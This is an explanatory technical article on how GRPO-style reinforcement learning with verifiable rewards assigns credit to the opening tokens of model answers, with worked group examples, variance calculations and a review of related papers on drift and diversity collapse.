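# Over-crediting of first tokens when a language model is trained on one reward per answer

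## What does one reward at the end of an answer say about each token?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model attempts a problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable. In the most common version, every word of an attempt gets the same adjustment, including both the line that solved the problem and the opening "To" or "Let". The worry about over-crediting is that opening words gain probability from successes they did little to cause, and that the model ends up starting its answers in fewer ways than it should.

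### How a model writes an answer and a program scores it

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the prefix, which is the text generated so far. A sampler draws one token using these probabilities and appends it to the prefix. This repeats until the sampler draws a token that ends the answer. Researchers in reinforcement learning call the model a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible next action a probability, and they call one complete sampled answer, including its reasoning, a rollout.

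Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so the probability of a whole rollout $y$ for a prompt $x$ is a product:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The logarithm of that product is a sum with one term per token, so we can talk about a single token's share of a training update.

The score comes from a verifier, a program that checks the finished answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which gave RLVR its name, used three kinds. For grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset, the verifier extracted the final number in the response and compared it with the known solution. For competition problems from the MATH dataset, it tried several ways of finding the final answer before comparing. For prompts with formatting constraints, it checked whether the response met them. A correct response earned a reward of 10 and an incorrect one 0. Training on these rewards raised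 the smaller of two models, with 8 billion parameters, from 84.3 to 87.6 on GSM8K and from 42.0 to 43.7 on MATH, so a model can learn from a single score per answer.

The reward carries very little information, though. The mathematics verifiers do not check the reasoning, so a rollout in which two errors cancel earns as much as a correct derivation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, notes that such rewards are less noisy than human preferences but can be rare on hard problems, and that they usually capture only a narrow notion of quality. Answers are also long, so one yes-or-no reward covers many token choices. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on distributing credit in language-model training, puts a typical rollout at about 500 tokens for GSM8K-level problems and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard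 competition mathematics. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on the AIME 2025 competition.

### From one score to an update for every token

The algorithm that most often turns the score into an update is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls the "workhorse" of the area. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ rollouts, scores them, and compares each score with the rest of the group:

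$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage, which measures how far $R_i$ is above or below the group's average reward, in units of the group's standard deviation. The update raises the probability of the rollout's tokens if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 rollouts per question and scored them with a learned reward model. RLVR replaces the reward model with a verifier and uses the same formula.

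*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that an answer's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with the others in its group. In a group of eight, a correct answer has an advantage of +0.577 if six rollouts succeed and +1.732 if only two do. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

GRPO then uses broadcast credit, which gives every token of a rollout that rollout's advantage. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that *Tulu 3* used, trains a second network alongside the policy. That network estimates at each token how well the answer is going, and PPO uses the estimates to compute a separate advantage for each token. *DeepSeekMath* replaced the second network with the group average for two reasons. The network is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of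 memory and computation, and a reward that arrives only at the last token makes it hard to train accurate estimates at earlier tokens. The group average is one number per prompt, so it can't distinguish one token of a rollout from another.

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant in which a separate model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. The first token's advantage therefore includes the scores of every step, so even this variant does not isolate the effect of the opening.

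What does an advantage do to a token's probability? In the first update after sampling, each token contributes its advantage times the gradient of its log-probability, the gradient being the direction in which to move the model's parameters so that the token becomes more likely. For the first token $F_i$ of rollout $i$ the contribution is

$$A_i \, \nabla \log \pi(F_i \mid x)$$

up to a division by the rollout's length, which is the same for all tokens in that rollout. GRPO as first published adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, and that part does vary from token to token. It depends on how far a token's probability has moved, however, and not on whether the token helped, and as *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* notes, many implementations leave it out.

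*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) defines the first token as the earliest meaningful token of the response, after any leading whitespace and control markers, such as the marker that some models use to begin their reasoning. In mathematical answers it is usually a word like "First", "Let" or "To". A model that writes a program directly may begin with an import or a function definition, which already determines a little of the program's structure. An opening is the first token plus the next few tokens or the first step after it.

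The first token is the only position at which every rollout in a group is certain to have the same context, the prompt, so the group allows a direct comparison between first tokens. By the hundredth token the rollouts have usually diverged, so their next tokens are sampled in different contexts. The first token also conditions everything that comes later. Even a word with almost no mathematical content can make some continuations more likely than others, so one cannot assume it had no effect on the result.

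### A group of eight

Take a prompt for which the model samples eight rollouts, six of them correct. With rewards of 1 and 0 the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433 = +0.577 and each wrong one −0.75 / 0.433 = −1.732. (This uses the standard deviation that divides by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes it out. Dividing by seven instead of eight gives +0.540 and −1.620, and changes nothing of substance.) Five rollouts begin with "To" and three with "Let":

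| First token | Rollouts | Correct | Wrong | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "To" | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 × 0.577 − 1.732 = +0.577 |
| "Let" | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 × 0.577 − 1.732 = −0.577 |

Adding up the advantages like this is valid provided the rollouts are equally long. The model's last layer gives every token a raw score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Let p be the current probability of "To". The gradient of a rollout's log-probability with respect to the score of "To" is 1 − p if the rollout begins with "To" and −p if it begins with anything else. The update multiplies each rollout's gradient by its advantage and adds the results over the group. Because the advantages in a group always sum to zero, the terms containing p cancel, which leaves the sum in the table for "To". The update does not directly change the score of an opener that none of the eight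 rollouts used.

So after this group, the model is slightly more likely to begin with "To" and slightly less likely to begin with "Let", because answers beginning with "To" succeeded four times out of five and those beginning with "Let" succeeded two times out of three.

That is hardly evidence. Suppose the two openers are equally good and the two failures fall at random among the eight rollouts. There are 28 ways to place them. In 15 of the 28, or 54 percent, one failure lands on each side, as in the result above. In 10 more, both failures land among the "To" rollouts, and the sum for "To" is −1.732. In the last 3, both land among the "Let" rollouts, and the sum for "To" is +2.887. The sums average to zero over all 28 placements because the openers are equally good, but a real group has only one placement. An arithmetic slip several hundred tokens into a single rollout can therefore determine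 whether "To" goes up or down.

### An old problem

The credit-assignment problem is to work out which of many decisions deserves the credit for a result. Marvin Minsky posed it in 1961 with the example of a program that plays chess or checkers. A win follows from a vast number of internal decisions, and the win alone does not show which of them mattered. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, presented REINFORCE, a family of algorithms in which a single reward, minus a baseline, goes to every unit of a neural network at every time step. GRPO still follows this approach.

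Williams proved that the resulting update points in the right direction on average, but acknowledged that the version for tasks with one reward at the end was especially slow, as expected of a method that works by "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times". Three decades later, Zhang similarly calls giving every token the same advantage "a crude approximation", though one that works for shorter answers.

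### Three senses of over-crediting

Training over-credits a token when it raises the token's probability by more than the token's effect on success warrants. People who say that RLVR over-credits first tokens may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

People who say first tokens are over-credited may be talking about a single rollout. When a correct answer begins with "To", that token gets +0.577, exactly as much as the token that set up the right equation. If "To" contributed almost nothing, it has received credit that belongs to other tokens. Over-crediting in this sense is almost inevitable, because broadcast credit doesn't separate the tokens that mattered from those that didn't. It can over-penalize a token just as easily. In the one wrong rollout that began with "To", that token got −1.732 for a mistake to which it may have contributed nothing.

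Zhang points out that the credit any action deserves depends on which alternative it is compared with and on how the answer continues afterwards. For example, "To" might look helpful compared with an opener that leads the model to guess, but worthless compared with "Let". A natural choice is to compare the opener's value, meaning the current policy's chance of reaching a correct answer when it continues from that opener, with the policy's average chance over all the openers it might have used.

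We can use that yardstick to check whether an opener's net push, summed over the rollouts in a group, is larger than its value warrants. In the group of eight, "To" had a net push of +0.577. If "To" and "Let" each lead to correct answers 75 percent of the time, the warranted push is zero and all of the +0.577 is excess. If the true success rates are 80 percent for "To" and 67 percent for "Let", the push is the right size. The eight rollouts are consistent with both possibilities, and telling them apart would require sampling many more continuations from each opener. It also matters whether the excess comes from chance, which later groups can undo, or goes in the same direction every time.

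In the last sense, over-crediting happens over a whole training run, when a first token's probability climbs over hundreds of updates without a matching gain in correctness. This is the sense with practical consequences, because a model that nearly always starts the same way may stop reaching solutions that start differently. Kim and No report a pattern of this sort. The probability of the most likely first token rose steadily during their GRPO training, although in their measurements the choice of first token was only weakly related to whether the answer was correct.

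A climb of that kind can happen even when the credit is right on average. Williams discusses a very simple learner that chooses between two actions and eventually settles permanently on one. Its average movement is always toward the better action, but it always has some chance of settling on the worse one. Williams compares it to a random walk with a barrier at each end, which can drift toward one barrier and still reach the other and stay there. If two openers had nearly equal value, a policy would have very little drift to correct an unlucky start. How far this applies to a large model, which uses the same parameters for every prompt, has to be tested.

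Kim and No's explanation of the climb draws on all of these senses. They argue that the opener gets the same credit as the tokens that solve the problem, and that the most common opener, because it is common, has the most chances to appear in rollouts with a positive advantage. The equal credit follows directly from the formula. The argument from frequency is incomplete, because a common opener also has the most chances to appear in rollouts with a negative advantage. In the group of eight, the one failure that began with "To" cancelled the credit from three of the four successes that began with it.

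## Is the first token credited wrongly on average, or only by chance?

In the simplest version of the algorithm, the first token is credited wrongly only by chance. In a single rollout, it gets credit for a result that mostly depended on later tokens, but over many rollouts the random variation in later tokens averages out, leaving the first token's own effect. This distinction matters because more samples reduce a chance error but not a systematic one.

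### Averaging over the continuations

Split a rollout into its first token $f$ and the continuation $z$ that follows it. Let $R$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $V(f)$ be the opener's value. Without a baseline, REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of the first token's log-probability by $R$. The average of that product over all possible rollouts is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R\,\nabla\log\pi(f\mid x)\right]=\sum_f \pi(f\mid x)\Big[\sum_z \pi(z\mid x,f)\,R(f,z)\Big]\nabla\log\pi(f\mid x)=\sum_f \pi(f\mid x)\,V(f)\,\nabla\log\pi(f\mid x)$$

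The gradient depends only on the opener, so it can come outside the inner sum. That sum is then the success rate over all continuations of the opener, which is $V(f)$ by definition. An arithmetic error 400 tokens into a rollout changes that rollout's update, but it affects the average update only in proportion to how often such errors follow that opener.

Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward does not change this average, provided $b$ does not depend on the rollout's own tokens. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives the standard reason. The subtracted term averages to $b$ times $\sum_f \pi(f\mid x)\nabla\log\pi(f\mid x)$, which is $b$ times the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. If we choose $b = V(x)$, the policy's success rate over all its openers, the first token's average multiplier becomes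 $V(f) - V(x)$, which is the credit the opener deserves by the previous section's measure.

The same argument works at every later position. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive GRPO in this way and note that one rollout's reward is an unbiased but very noisy sample of a token's value. They also call identical credit for all tokens a "credit assignment failure", meaning that a single rollout contains no information about which of its tokens mattered. This is compatible with unbiasedness, which is a property of the average over many rollouts. It also follows from their derivation that the group mean is the natural baseline for the first token, because it estimates $V(x)$, the chance of success before any token has appeared. A token in the middle of an answer would need the value of its own longer prefix,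 which GRPO does not estimate.

### What changes in practice

GRPO subtracts a group mean from each reward, and that mean includes the reward itself, so the baseline is not quite independent of the rollout. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that the result is $(G-1)/G$ times the difference between the reward and the mean reward of the other rollouts, where $G$ is the group size. For a group of eight, this makes every token's update seven eighths as large, which is harmless because a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it.

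Dividing by the group's standard deviation is a bigger change. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) and *ViRA* (2026), two papers on training agents, point out that the divisor depends on all the rewards in the group, including the one it rescales, so the proof of unbiasedness no longer applies. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out the bias when rewards only mark answers as right or wrong. For a given prompt, the expected update is the gradient of the success probability times a positive number that depends only on that probability and the group size.

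Their proof fixes the number of successes among the other rollouts. The remaining rollout then has one advantage if it is right and another if it is wrong, so its average advantage after opener $f$ is a linear function of $V(f)$. This step also works for the first token's term alone. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore changes the size of the first token's expected update but not its direction, and two equally good openers still get an expected update of zero.

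The division does change how much weight each prompt gets relative to the others. In large groups, a prompt with success rate $p$ gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 for a prompt that the model solves half the time and about 3.1 for one that it solves 87.8 percent of the time. Bay and Yearick calculated that, across 215,608 problems with known solve rates, very easy and very hard problems contribute 24.7 percent of the gradient with the division and 13.9 percent without it. The same parameters produce the opener for every prompt, so an opener that helps on those problems but hurts on problems of medium difficulty could become more likely even as average success falls.

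With graded rewards, such as the fraction of unit tests that a program passes, even the result for a single prompt no longer holds. Suppose one opener always scores 0.1, and another scores 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, so their average rewards are equal. In a group of two with one rollout from each, the normalised advantages are always +1 and −1, however much the rewards differ. The steady opener gets the +1 nine times out of ten, so GRPO wrongly favours it on average.

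Reusing samples also biases the first token's credit. Training code often takes several gradient steps on one batch of rollouts, and after the first step the policy is no longer the one that produced them. GRPO multiplies each token's term by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. For the first token, this corrects the frequency of each opener, but the success rates still come from the old policy's continuations. GRPO also clips the ratio, so a token stops contributing to the update once its probability has moved past a set limit in the direction of its advantage. Clipping has no effect at the first step, as Bay and Yearick note, because the ratio is then exactly 1, but later it can affect openers unequally. With a limit of 20 percent, an opener that starts at probability 0.1 stops being pushed up at 0.12, whereas one that starts at 0.9 never reaches its limit, which would be 1.08.

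### Two openers that succeed 88 and 86 percent of the time

Suppose a model begins with "To" with probability 0.9 and "Let" with probability 0.1. It answers correctly 88 percent of the time after "To" and 86 percent after "Let", so its average success rate is 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.86 = 87.8 percent.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, give a first-order model of training pressure on openings that fits this case. They treat the opening as a single choice, hold the success rate after each opening fixed, and differentiate average success with respect to each opening's softmax score:

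$$\frac{\partial V(x)}{\partial u_f} = \pi(f\mid x)\,\big(V(f) - V(x)\big)$$

The push on "To" is 0.9 × (0.880 − 0.878) = +0.0018, and the push on "Let" is 0.1 × (0.860 − 0.878) = −0.0018. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which Davis and Recht express as a multiplier. For groups of eight at this success rate, the multiplier is about 2.27, so the pushes become +0.0041 and −0.0041.

By the standard of average success, the update correctly raises the probability of the common opener, "To", because answers that begin with it succeed slightly more often. If the update continued until the model always began with "To", average success would rise from 87.8 to 88.0 percent, but the model would no longer produce answers that begin with "Let". For anyone who wants varied answers, that gain is too small to justify the loss.

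If we swap the success rates so that "Let" is the better opener, the average becomes 86.2 percent, and the expected update is −0.0018 for "To" and +0.0018 for "Let". The expected update favours the better opener even when the other is nine times as common.

These are averages, and a real group is nowhere near large enough to reveal a gap of two points. With $n$ continuations from each opener, the standard error of the difference between the two measured success rates is

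$$\sqrt{\frac{0.88 \times 0.12 + 0.86 \times 0.14}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.226}{n}}$$

A gap of 0.02 equals two standard errors when $n$ is 2,260, but a typical group has only eight rollouts in total. Ordinary training also samples the openers unequally. Because "Let" begins only a tenth of the rollouts, the same precision would take about 13,200 rollouts, or 1,650 groups of eight.

In 43 percent of groups, all eight rollouts begin with "To". Their advantages multiply the same first-token gradient and add up to zero, so if the answers are equally long, the group has no direct effect on the opener. Across all groups, the push on "To" has a standard deviation of about 0.037, roughly twenty times its average, so the direction in which a single group moves the opener is almost entirely luck. The push is calculated from each reward minus the mean of the other seven, before dividing by the rewards'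 standard deviation.

Training pools evidence across prompts. If starting with "To" were two points better on nearly every prompt, a few thousand groups from different prompts could reveal that advantage. Pooling helps much less if the better first token varies from prompt to prompt.

### Does a common opener gain because it is common?

Kim and No argue that the most common opener gains because it has more chances to appear in successful rollouts. We can test this by giving "To" and "Let" the same success rate $V$, keeping their probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1, and leaving out the baseline so that only successful rollouts update the model. This setup is the most favourable to their argument.

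A common opener gets no advantage on average if all the openers are equally good. "To" begins nine rollouts in ten, and each success raises its score by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, for an average gain of 0.9 × 0.1 × $V$ = 0.09$V$. "Let" begins one rollout in ten. When one of those succeeds, the softmax gradient lowers the score of "To" by 0.9, for an average loss of 0.1 × 0.9 × $V$ = 0.09$V$. The gain and loss cancel exactly. With a baseline, failures also change the score, but they are split between the two openers in the same nine-to-one ratio, so the expected change is still zero.

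A weaker version of the argument holds when some openers are worse than others. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) consider two correct solutions to a problem that the model sometimes gets wrong. Both solutions score above the average, so both become more likely, but the more common one gains more and the ratio between them widens. The same can happen to openers. Suppose "To" has probability 0.6 and "Let" 0.3, each succeeding 90 percent of the time, and a third opener has probability 0.1 and succeeds half the time. The average success rate is 86 percent, and Zhou and Li's formula gives pushes of +0.024 for "To", +0.012 for "Let" and −0.036 for the third, so "To" becomes more likely relative to "Let" even though both succeed equally often.

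The effect comes from the softmax, which makes the gradient on an option's score proportional to the option's current probability. For the same reason, the more common of two equally bad openers falls faster. The effect weakens as the bad opener disappears, because the good openers are then close to the average. It should be small for the first tokens that Kim and No studied, since they found similar success rates after common and rare openers. The steady climb they measured in the top opener's probability therefore needs another cause, such as small real differences in value, random drift, or the training settings.

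### Random drift and why it is hard to undo

If two openers are equally good, the gap between their scores follows a random walk, much like Williams's learner with two actions. Both the steps and any correction get smaller as one opener approaches certainty. The table gives figures for "To" as it becomes more common. The third column is for the case where "Let" is two points better than "To", and the fourth uses an average success rate of 87.8 percent.

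| Probability of "To" | Groups of eight with at least one "Let" | Average correction towards "Let" | Random push from one group (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 0.005 | 0.062 |
| 0.9 | 57% | 0.0018 | 0.037 |
| 0.99 | 7.7% | 0.0002 | 0.012 |
| 0.999 | 0.8% | 0.00002 | 0.004 |

The correction is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of "To", and the random push is proportional to the square root of $p(1-p)$. As $p$ rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the correction becomes 90 times weaker, but the random push becomes only about 10 times weaker. A policy that has drifted to 0.999 can still come back, but the fact that "Let" is better does little to bring it back.

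Zhou and Li describe the same feedback in terms of successes. The chance that a group of $G$ rollouts contains at least one success through opener $f$ is $1 - (1 - \pi(f\mid x)V(f))^G$. For "Let", which succeeds 86 percent of the time, and groups of eight, that chance is 51 percent when the opener's probability is 0.1 and under 7 percent when it is 0.01. They conclude that early sampling imbalances compound during training. Their gradient formula supports a weaker claim, because with fixed success rates a rare opener that beats the average still becomes more likely, though slowly. Runaway growth of an early imbalance therefore also requires noise or a real difference in value.

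A real difference could develop if the policy got little practice at continuing from rare openers. Zhou and Li found some evidence against this on an arithmetic puzzle, where the model got better during training at completing solutions from openings it was given.

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) gives an older theory of how policies lock onto a choice. It studies bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of a few actions and receives a reward. It calls an update "committal" if picking an action tends to make that action more probable regardless of its quality. This happens when the baseline is too low, because nearly every reward then counts as a success. In one experiment, the two actions were worth 1 and 0 and the baseline was −1. Out of 100 trials at each of three step sizes, 5, 14 and 22 settled on the worthless action. With a high baseline,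 the learner tends to move away from whatever it just tried, so it keeps trying the alternatives. When the baseline was the policy's average reward, which GRPO's group mean estimates, runs on a three-action problem reached the best action, though sometimes slowly.

Those failures occurred with the natural policy gradient, which divides the step by the probability of the sampled action. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) proved that, with noisy sampling, a plain softmax gradient converges in probability to the best action, whereas the natural gradient and another accelerated method each have a positive chance of settling permanently on a worse one. It also proved that, without outside information about which action is best, a method that is certain to find it cannot converge faster than a rate of $1/t$, where $t$ is the number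 of steps. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) found that an average-reward baseline can make even the natural gradient converge to the best policy, more by making updates less aggressive than by reducing their variance.

This may carry over to openers only in part. GRPO has the right kind of baseline, but Mei and colleagues assume that each action always earns the same reward and that one action is strictly best. An opener's reward varies from rollout to rollout, and several openers may be equally good, leaving no single best one to converge to. GRPO is also not a plain softmax gradient. It takes its clipping from PPO, and Mei and colleagues mention that researchers often interpret PPO as a form of natural gradient.

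Simulations of GRPO itself show the drift more directly. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, built a toy policy that chooses among 300 complete responses. Two sets of 20 correct responses started out equally probable and together held about 96 percent of the probability. With infinitely many samples per step, the two sets stayed equally probable. With groups of 8, 16 or 32 samples, their probabilities diverged by chance, generally more in the smaller groups.

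The same researchers then ran 900 trials, some with sets of unequal size, and counted a set as under-sampled once a group contained fewer than one of its responses on average. In 92.4 percent of the trials, one set became under-sampled within 1,000 steps, and only 2.6 percent of those recovered within the next 200. These figures don't measure drift alone, because in the trials with unequal sets the larger one also had the head start that Lochab and colleagues describe. The toy policy has only one prompt and a separate parameter for each response, whereas a language model shares its parameters across thousands of prompts. Random pushes from different prompts may therefore partly cancel, and a preference learned on some prompts may spread to others.

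### Correct credit for an objective that ignores diversity

A model can lose openers even if every token gets exactly the credit it deserves, because the objective does not include diversity. Lochab and colleagues prove that any policy that produces only correct answers maximises the RLVR objective. A policy that always gives the same correct answer therefore scores the same as one that spreads its probability evenly over a hundred correct answers. Once all the answers are correct, no gradient favours either policy, so chance and the details of the algorithm determine where the model ends up.

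A penalty for drifting from the starting model breaks the tie. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the ideal optimum then multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so correct answers keep their original proportions. As the penalty becomes very weak, the optimum approaches the starting model with its wrong answers removed. In the example above, "To" would then begin 0.9 × 0.88 / 0.878 = 90.2 percent of answers, up from 90 percent. Zhou and Li's formula pushes this share towards 100 percent because it holds the success rates at 88 and 86 percent. At the ideal optimum, every continuation succeeds, so "To" loses its advantage. A policy that settles on one opener before it has learned to continue well from the others therefore ends up narrower than the penalised objective requires.

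In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 epochs with eight rollouts per problem. After epoch 5, its success rate on the training problems rose from 69 to 77 percent, while its accuracy on held-out problems stayed near 72 percent. Between epochs 5 and 20, its average accuracy on two harder benchmarks went from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, but the chance that at least one of 256 sampled answers was correct fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. They attribute the fall to a cycle in which the more probable correct answers appear more often and so receive more reinforcement.

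Training success kept rising, so the updates were still improving what the objective measures. The lost coverage is therefore not evidence that tokens were credited wrongly, and crediting each token more accurately might not have prevented it.

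## What credit does an opening get when right and wrong attempts share it?

When right and wrong attempts share an opening, GRPO in effect credits the opening with their average result, even though every token within a rollout gets the same advantage. Two papers from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning appear to contradict each other about this. In a workshop paper, Mishra and colleagues prove that credit within a rollout is uniform. In the main conference paper *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that GRPO is equivalent to training with a process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of an answer.

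The two theorems are compatible because the first is about the advantage attached to a token in one rollout, and the second is about the total advantage over all rollouts that contain the same token after the same prefix.

In the group of eight from the first section, the advantages of the five rollouts that began with "To" added up to +0.577. We can also calculate this total from success rates. The rollouts that began with "To" succeeded 80 percent of the time and the whole group 75 percent, which gives 5 × (0.80 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.577. For the three that began with "Let", the total is 3 × (0.667 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −0.577.

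### The prefix tree

Sullivan and Koller arrange each group of rollouts in a prefix tree. The root is the whole group, and the tree branches wherever rollouts that have been identical so far choose different tokens. Each node is a set $\lambda$ of rollouts with the same prefix, and each leaf is a single rollout. The tokens that the rollouts in $\lambda$ have in common since the previous branching count as one step. That step's reward is the average final reward of the rollouts in $\lambda$, which gives it the advantage

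$$\hat{A}(\lambda) = \frac{\text{mean}(R_i : i \in \lambda) - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Writing $|\lambda|$ for the number of rollouts in the set, the proof depends on one identity:

$$\sum_{i \in \lambda} A_i = |\lambda| \, \hat{A}(\lambda)$$

This holds because GRPO subtracts the same mean from every reward in the group and divides by the same standard deviation. The rollouts in $\lambda$ have the same token after the same prefix, so the gradient of that token's log-probability is the same in all of them, and only the sum of their advantages affects the update. Replacing each $A_i$ with $\hat{A}(\lambda)$ leaves that sum, and therefore the update, unchanged.

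The proof assumes a token-level loss, which weights every token in the group equally, and a single update per batch, which keeps clipping from having any effect. Instead of using a token-level loss, GRPO as first published divides each rollout's update by its length, so a shared opening counts for more in a short answer than in a long one. Real training runs often violate one or both assumptions, and the equality is then only approximate.

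"Process reward model" usually refers to a trained model that scores individual steps. GRPO has no such model. A step's reward is the average final result of the rollouts that share it, so it is more reliable when more rollouts share the step. In the group of eight, the credit for "To" averages five results. Once a rollout has separated from all the others, every remaining token gets that rollout's single result. GRPO therefore has the most evidence per token in the opening, and Mishra and colleagues' complaint that filler gets as much credit as the critical reasoning step applies most strongly to the later, unshared part of an answer.

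Using the average reward for each shared prefix as the advantage does not by itself alter the update, because GRPO already does this implicitly. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (Tran, Yao and Yu, 2025) computes the same averages but also adds the change in the average at each branching point, which does alter the update.

### An opening that the whole group shares

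If every answer in the group shares a longer opening, the pushes on it cancel, as they did for "To" in the previous section, because the opening's average reward is the group average. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) gives an example from GSM8K with two rollouts that both begin "Let x be the number of apples". One then multiplies 5 by 3 and gets the right answer, while the other adds them and gets the wrong one. The pushes on the shared sentence cancel, so the reward affects only the text after the rollouts diverge.

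According to the paper, larger groups also leave a small residual because of unequal numbers of right and wrong answers and length weighting. But under Sullivan and Koller's assumptions, unequal numbers leave no residual. If seven of eight rollouts are right, seven advantages of +0.378 cancel one of −2.646. Length weighting does leave a residual, because it multiplies the advantages by different amounts before adding them.

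So "To" gains probability only if some rollouts begin differently and do worse, even when most answers that begin with "To" are right.

The credit for a shared opening cancels only if training includes the wrong answers. If we trained only on the correct rollouts, each with an advantage of +1, and every rollout in a group began with "To", each one would raise the probability of "To". *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares training with and without the wrong rollouts on mathematics problems. Training on correct rollouts alone mostly raised the probability of template and formatting tokens. When GRPO also used the wrong rollouts, the increases shifted towards nouns, verbs and the conjunctions that connect steps of reasoning.

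Cheng and colleagues also checked whether the tokens that GRPO made more likely were useful, by sampling continuations with and without each token and comparing success rates. These tokens had a higher estimated value than the ones GRPO made less likely, in both right and wrong rollouts. Cheng and colleagues attribute this partly to cancellation between identical tokens in different contexts, which the prefix tree does not cover. Their results are evidence against Mishra and colleagues' suggestion that uniform credit biases GRPO towards learning whole templates.

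### When the best answer has a below-average opening

Sullivan and Koller use a group of six rollouts to argue that the hidden step rewards have a flaw. Letters stand for tokens. Three rollouts begin with JKL. One of these continues with M and earns a reward of 1, and the other two continue with NQ and earn 0. The remaining three rollouts begin differently and earn 0.5 each. The group's mean reward is 0.42, and the mean for JKL is 0.33. The standard deviation is 0.376 (dividing by five rather than six), so we get:

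| Step | Rollouts | Mean reward | Advantage | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JKL | 3 | 0.33 | −0.22 | −0.66 |
| M, after JKL | 1 | 1.00 | +1.55 | +1.55 |
| NQ, after JKL | 2 | 0.00 | −1.11 | −2.21 |

The update pushes down the opening of the best rollout in the group. Three rollouts share that opening, so the push is three times as large as the advantage alone. Sullivan and Koller conclude that the model becomes less likely to produce its best answer.

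The best rollout can become more likely even when its opening, JKL, becomes less likely, because the same update makes M much more likely after JKL. Suppose that each branching point has its own softmax, that the policy's probabilities match the frequencies in the group, and that K and L always follow J. To first order, the log-probability of JKL then changes by −0.52 times the learning rate and that of M after JKL by +2.36 times the learning rate, so the best rollout as a whole becomes more likely.

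By the standard of the previous section, the negative credit for JKL is also correct. The model currently goes wrong two times out of three after JKL, so JKL is worse than the alternatives for this model. Once the model chooses M more than half the time, JKL earns more than the other openings' 0.5, and the expected push becomes positive.

An opening's value depends on how well the model can currently continue from it, so credit that is correct for the current policy can still lead training away from a better policy. If the model stops choosing JKL before it learns how to continue from it, it loses an opening that would have become the best one.

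### Should a shared opening count once or several times?

Sullivan and Koller object to the factor $|\lambda|$, the number of rollouts that share a step. They argue that multiplying a step's push by this factor discourages exploration of other steps when the step's advantage is positive, and makes it harder to exploit a good rollout that begins with the step when the advantage is negative. Their modified algorithm, λ-GRPO, divides each token's term by $|\lambda|$, so a step counts once however many rollouts contain it. The push on JKL shrinks from −0.66 to −0.22 but stays negative. They acknowledge that λ-GRPO only lessens the problem of good answers with poor openings.

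The factor is not an error if the goal is to maximise average reward. The policy gradient is an average over rollouts sampled from the policy, so an opening that begins nine rollouts in ten should account for nine tenths of that average. The same weight appears as $\pi(f \mid x)$ in the previous section's formula for the expected push on an opener, $\pi(f \mid x)(V(f) - V(x))$, and $|\lambda|/G$ estimates it from the group.

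The factor also makes statistical sense, because it weights each group's comparison in proportion to its precision. Suppose $k$ rollouts in a group begin with "Let" and the other $G-k$ with "To", and the results are about equally noisy for both. The variance of the difference between their success rates is then proportional to $1/k + 1/(G-k) = G/(k(G-k))$, and GRPO multiplies the measured difference by the inverse, $k(G-k)/G$. A group split four and four gets more than twice the weight of a group split one and seven. λ-GRPO gives these two groups the same weight when the two openers are equally probable.

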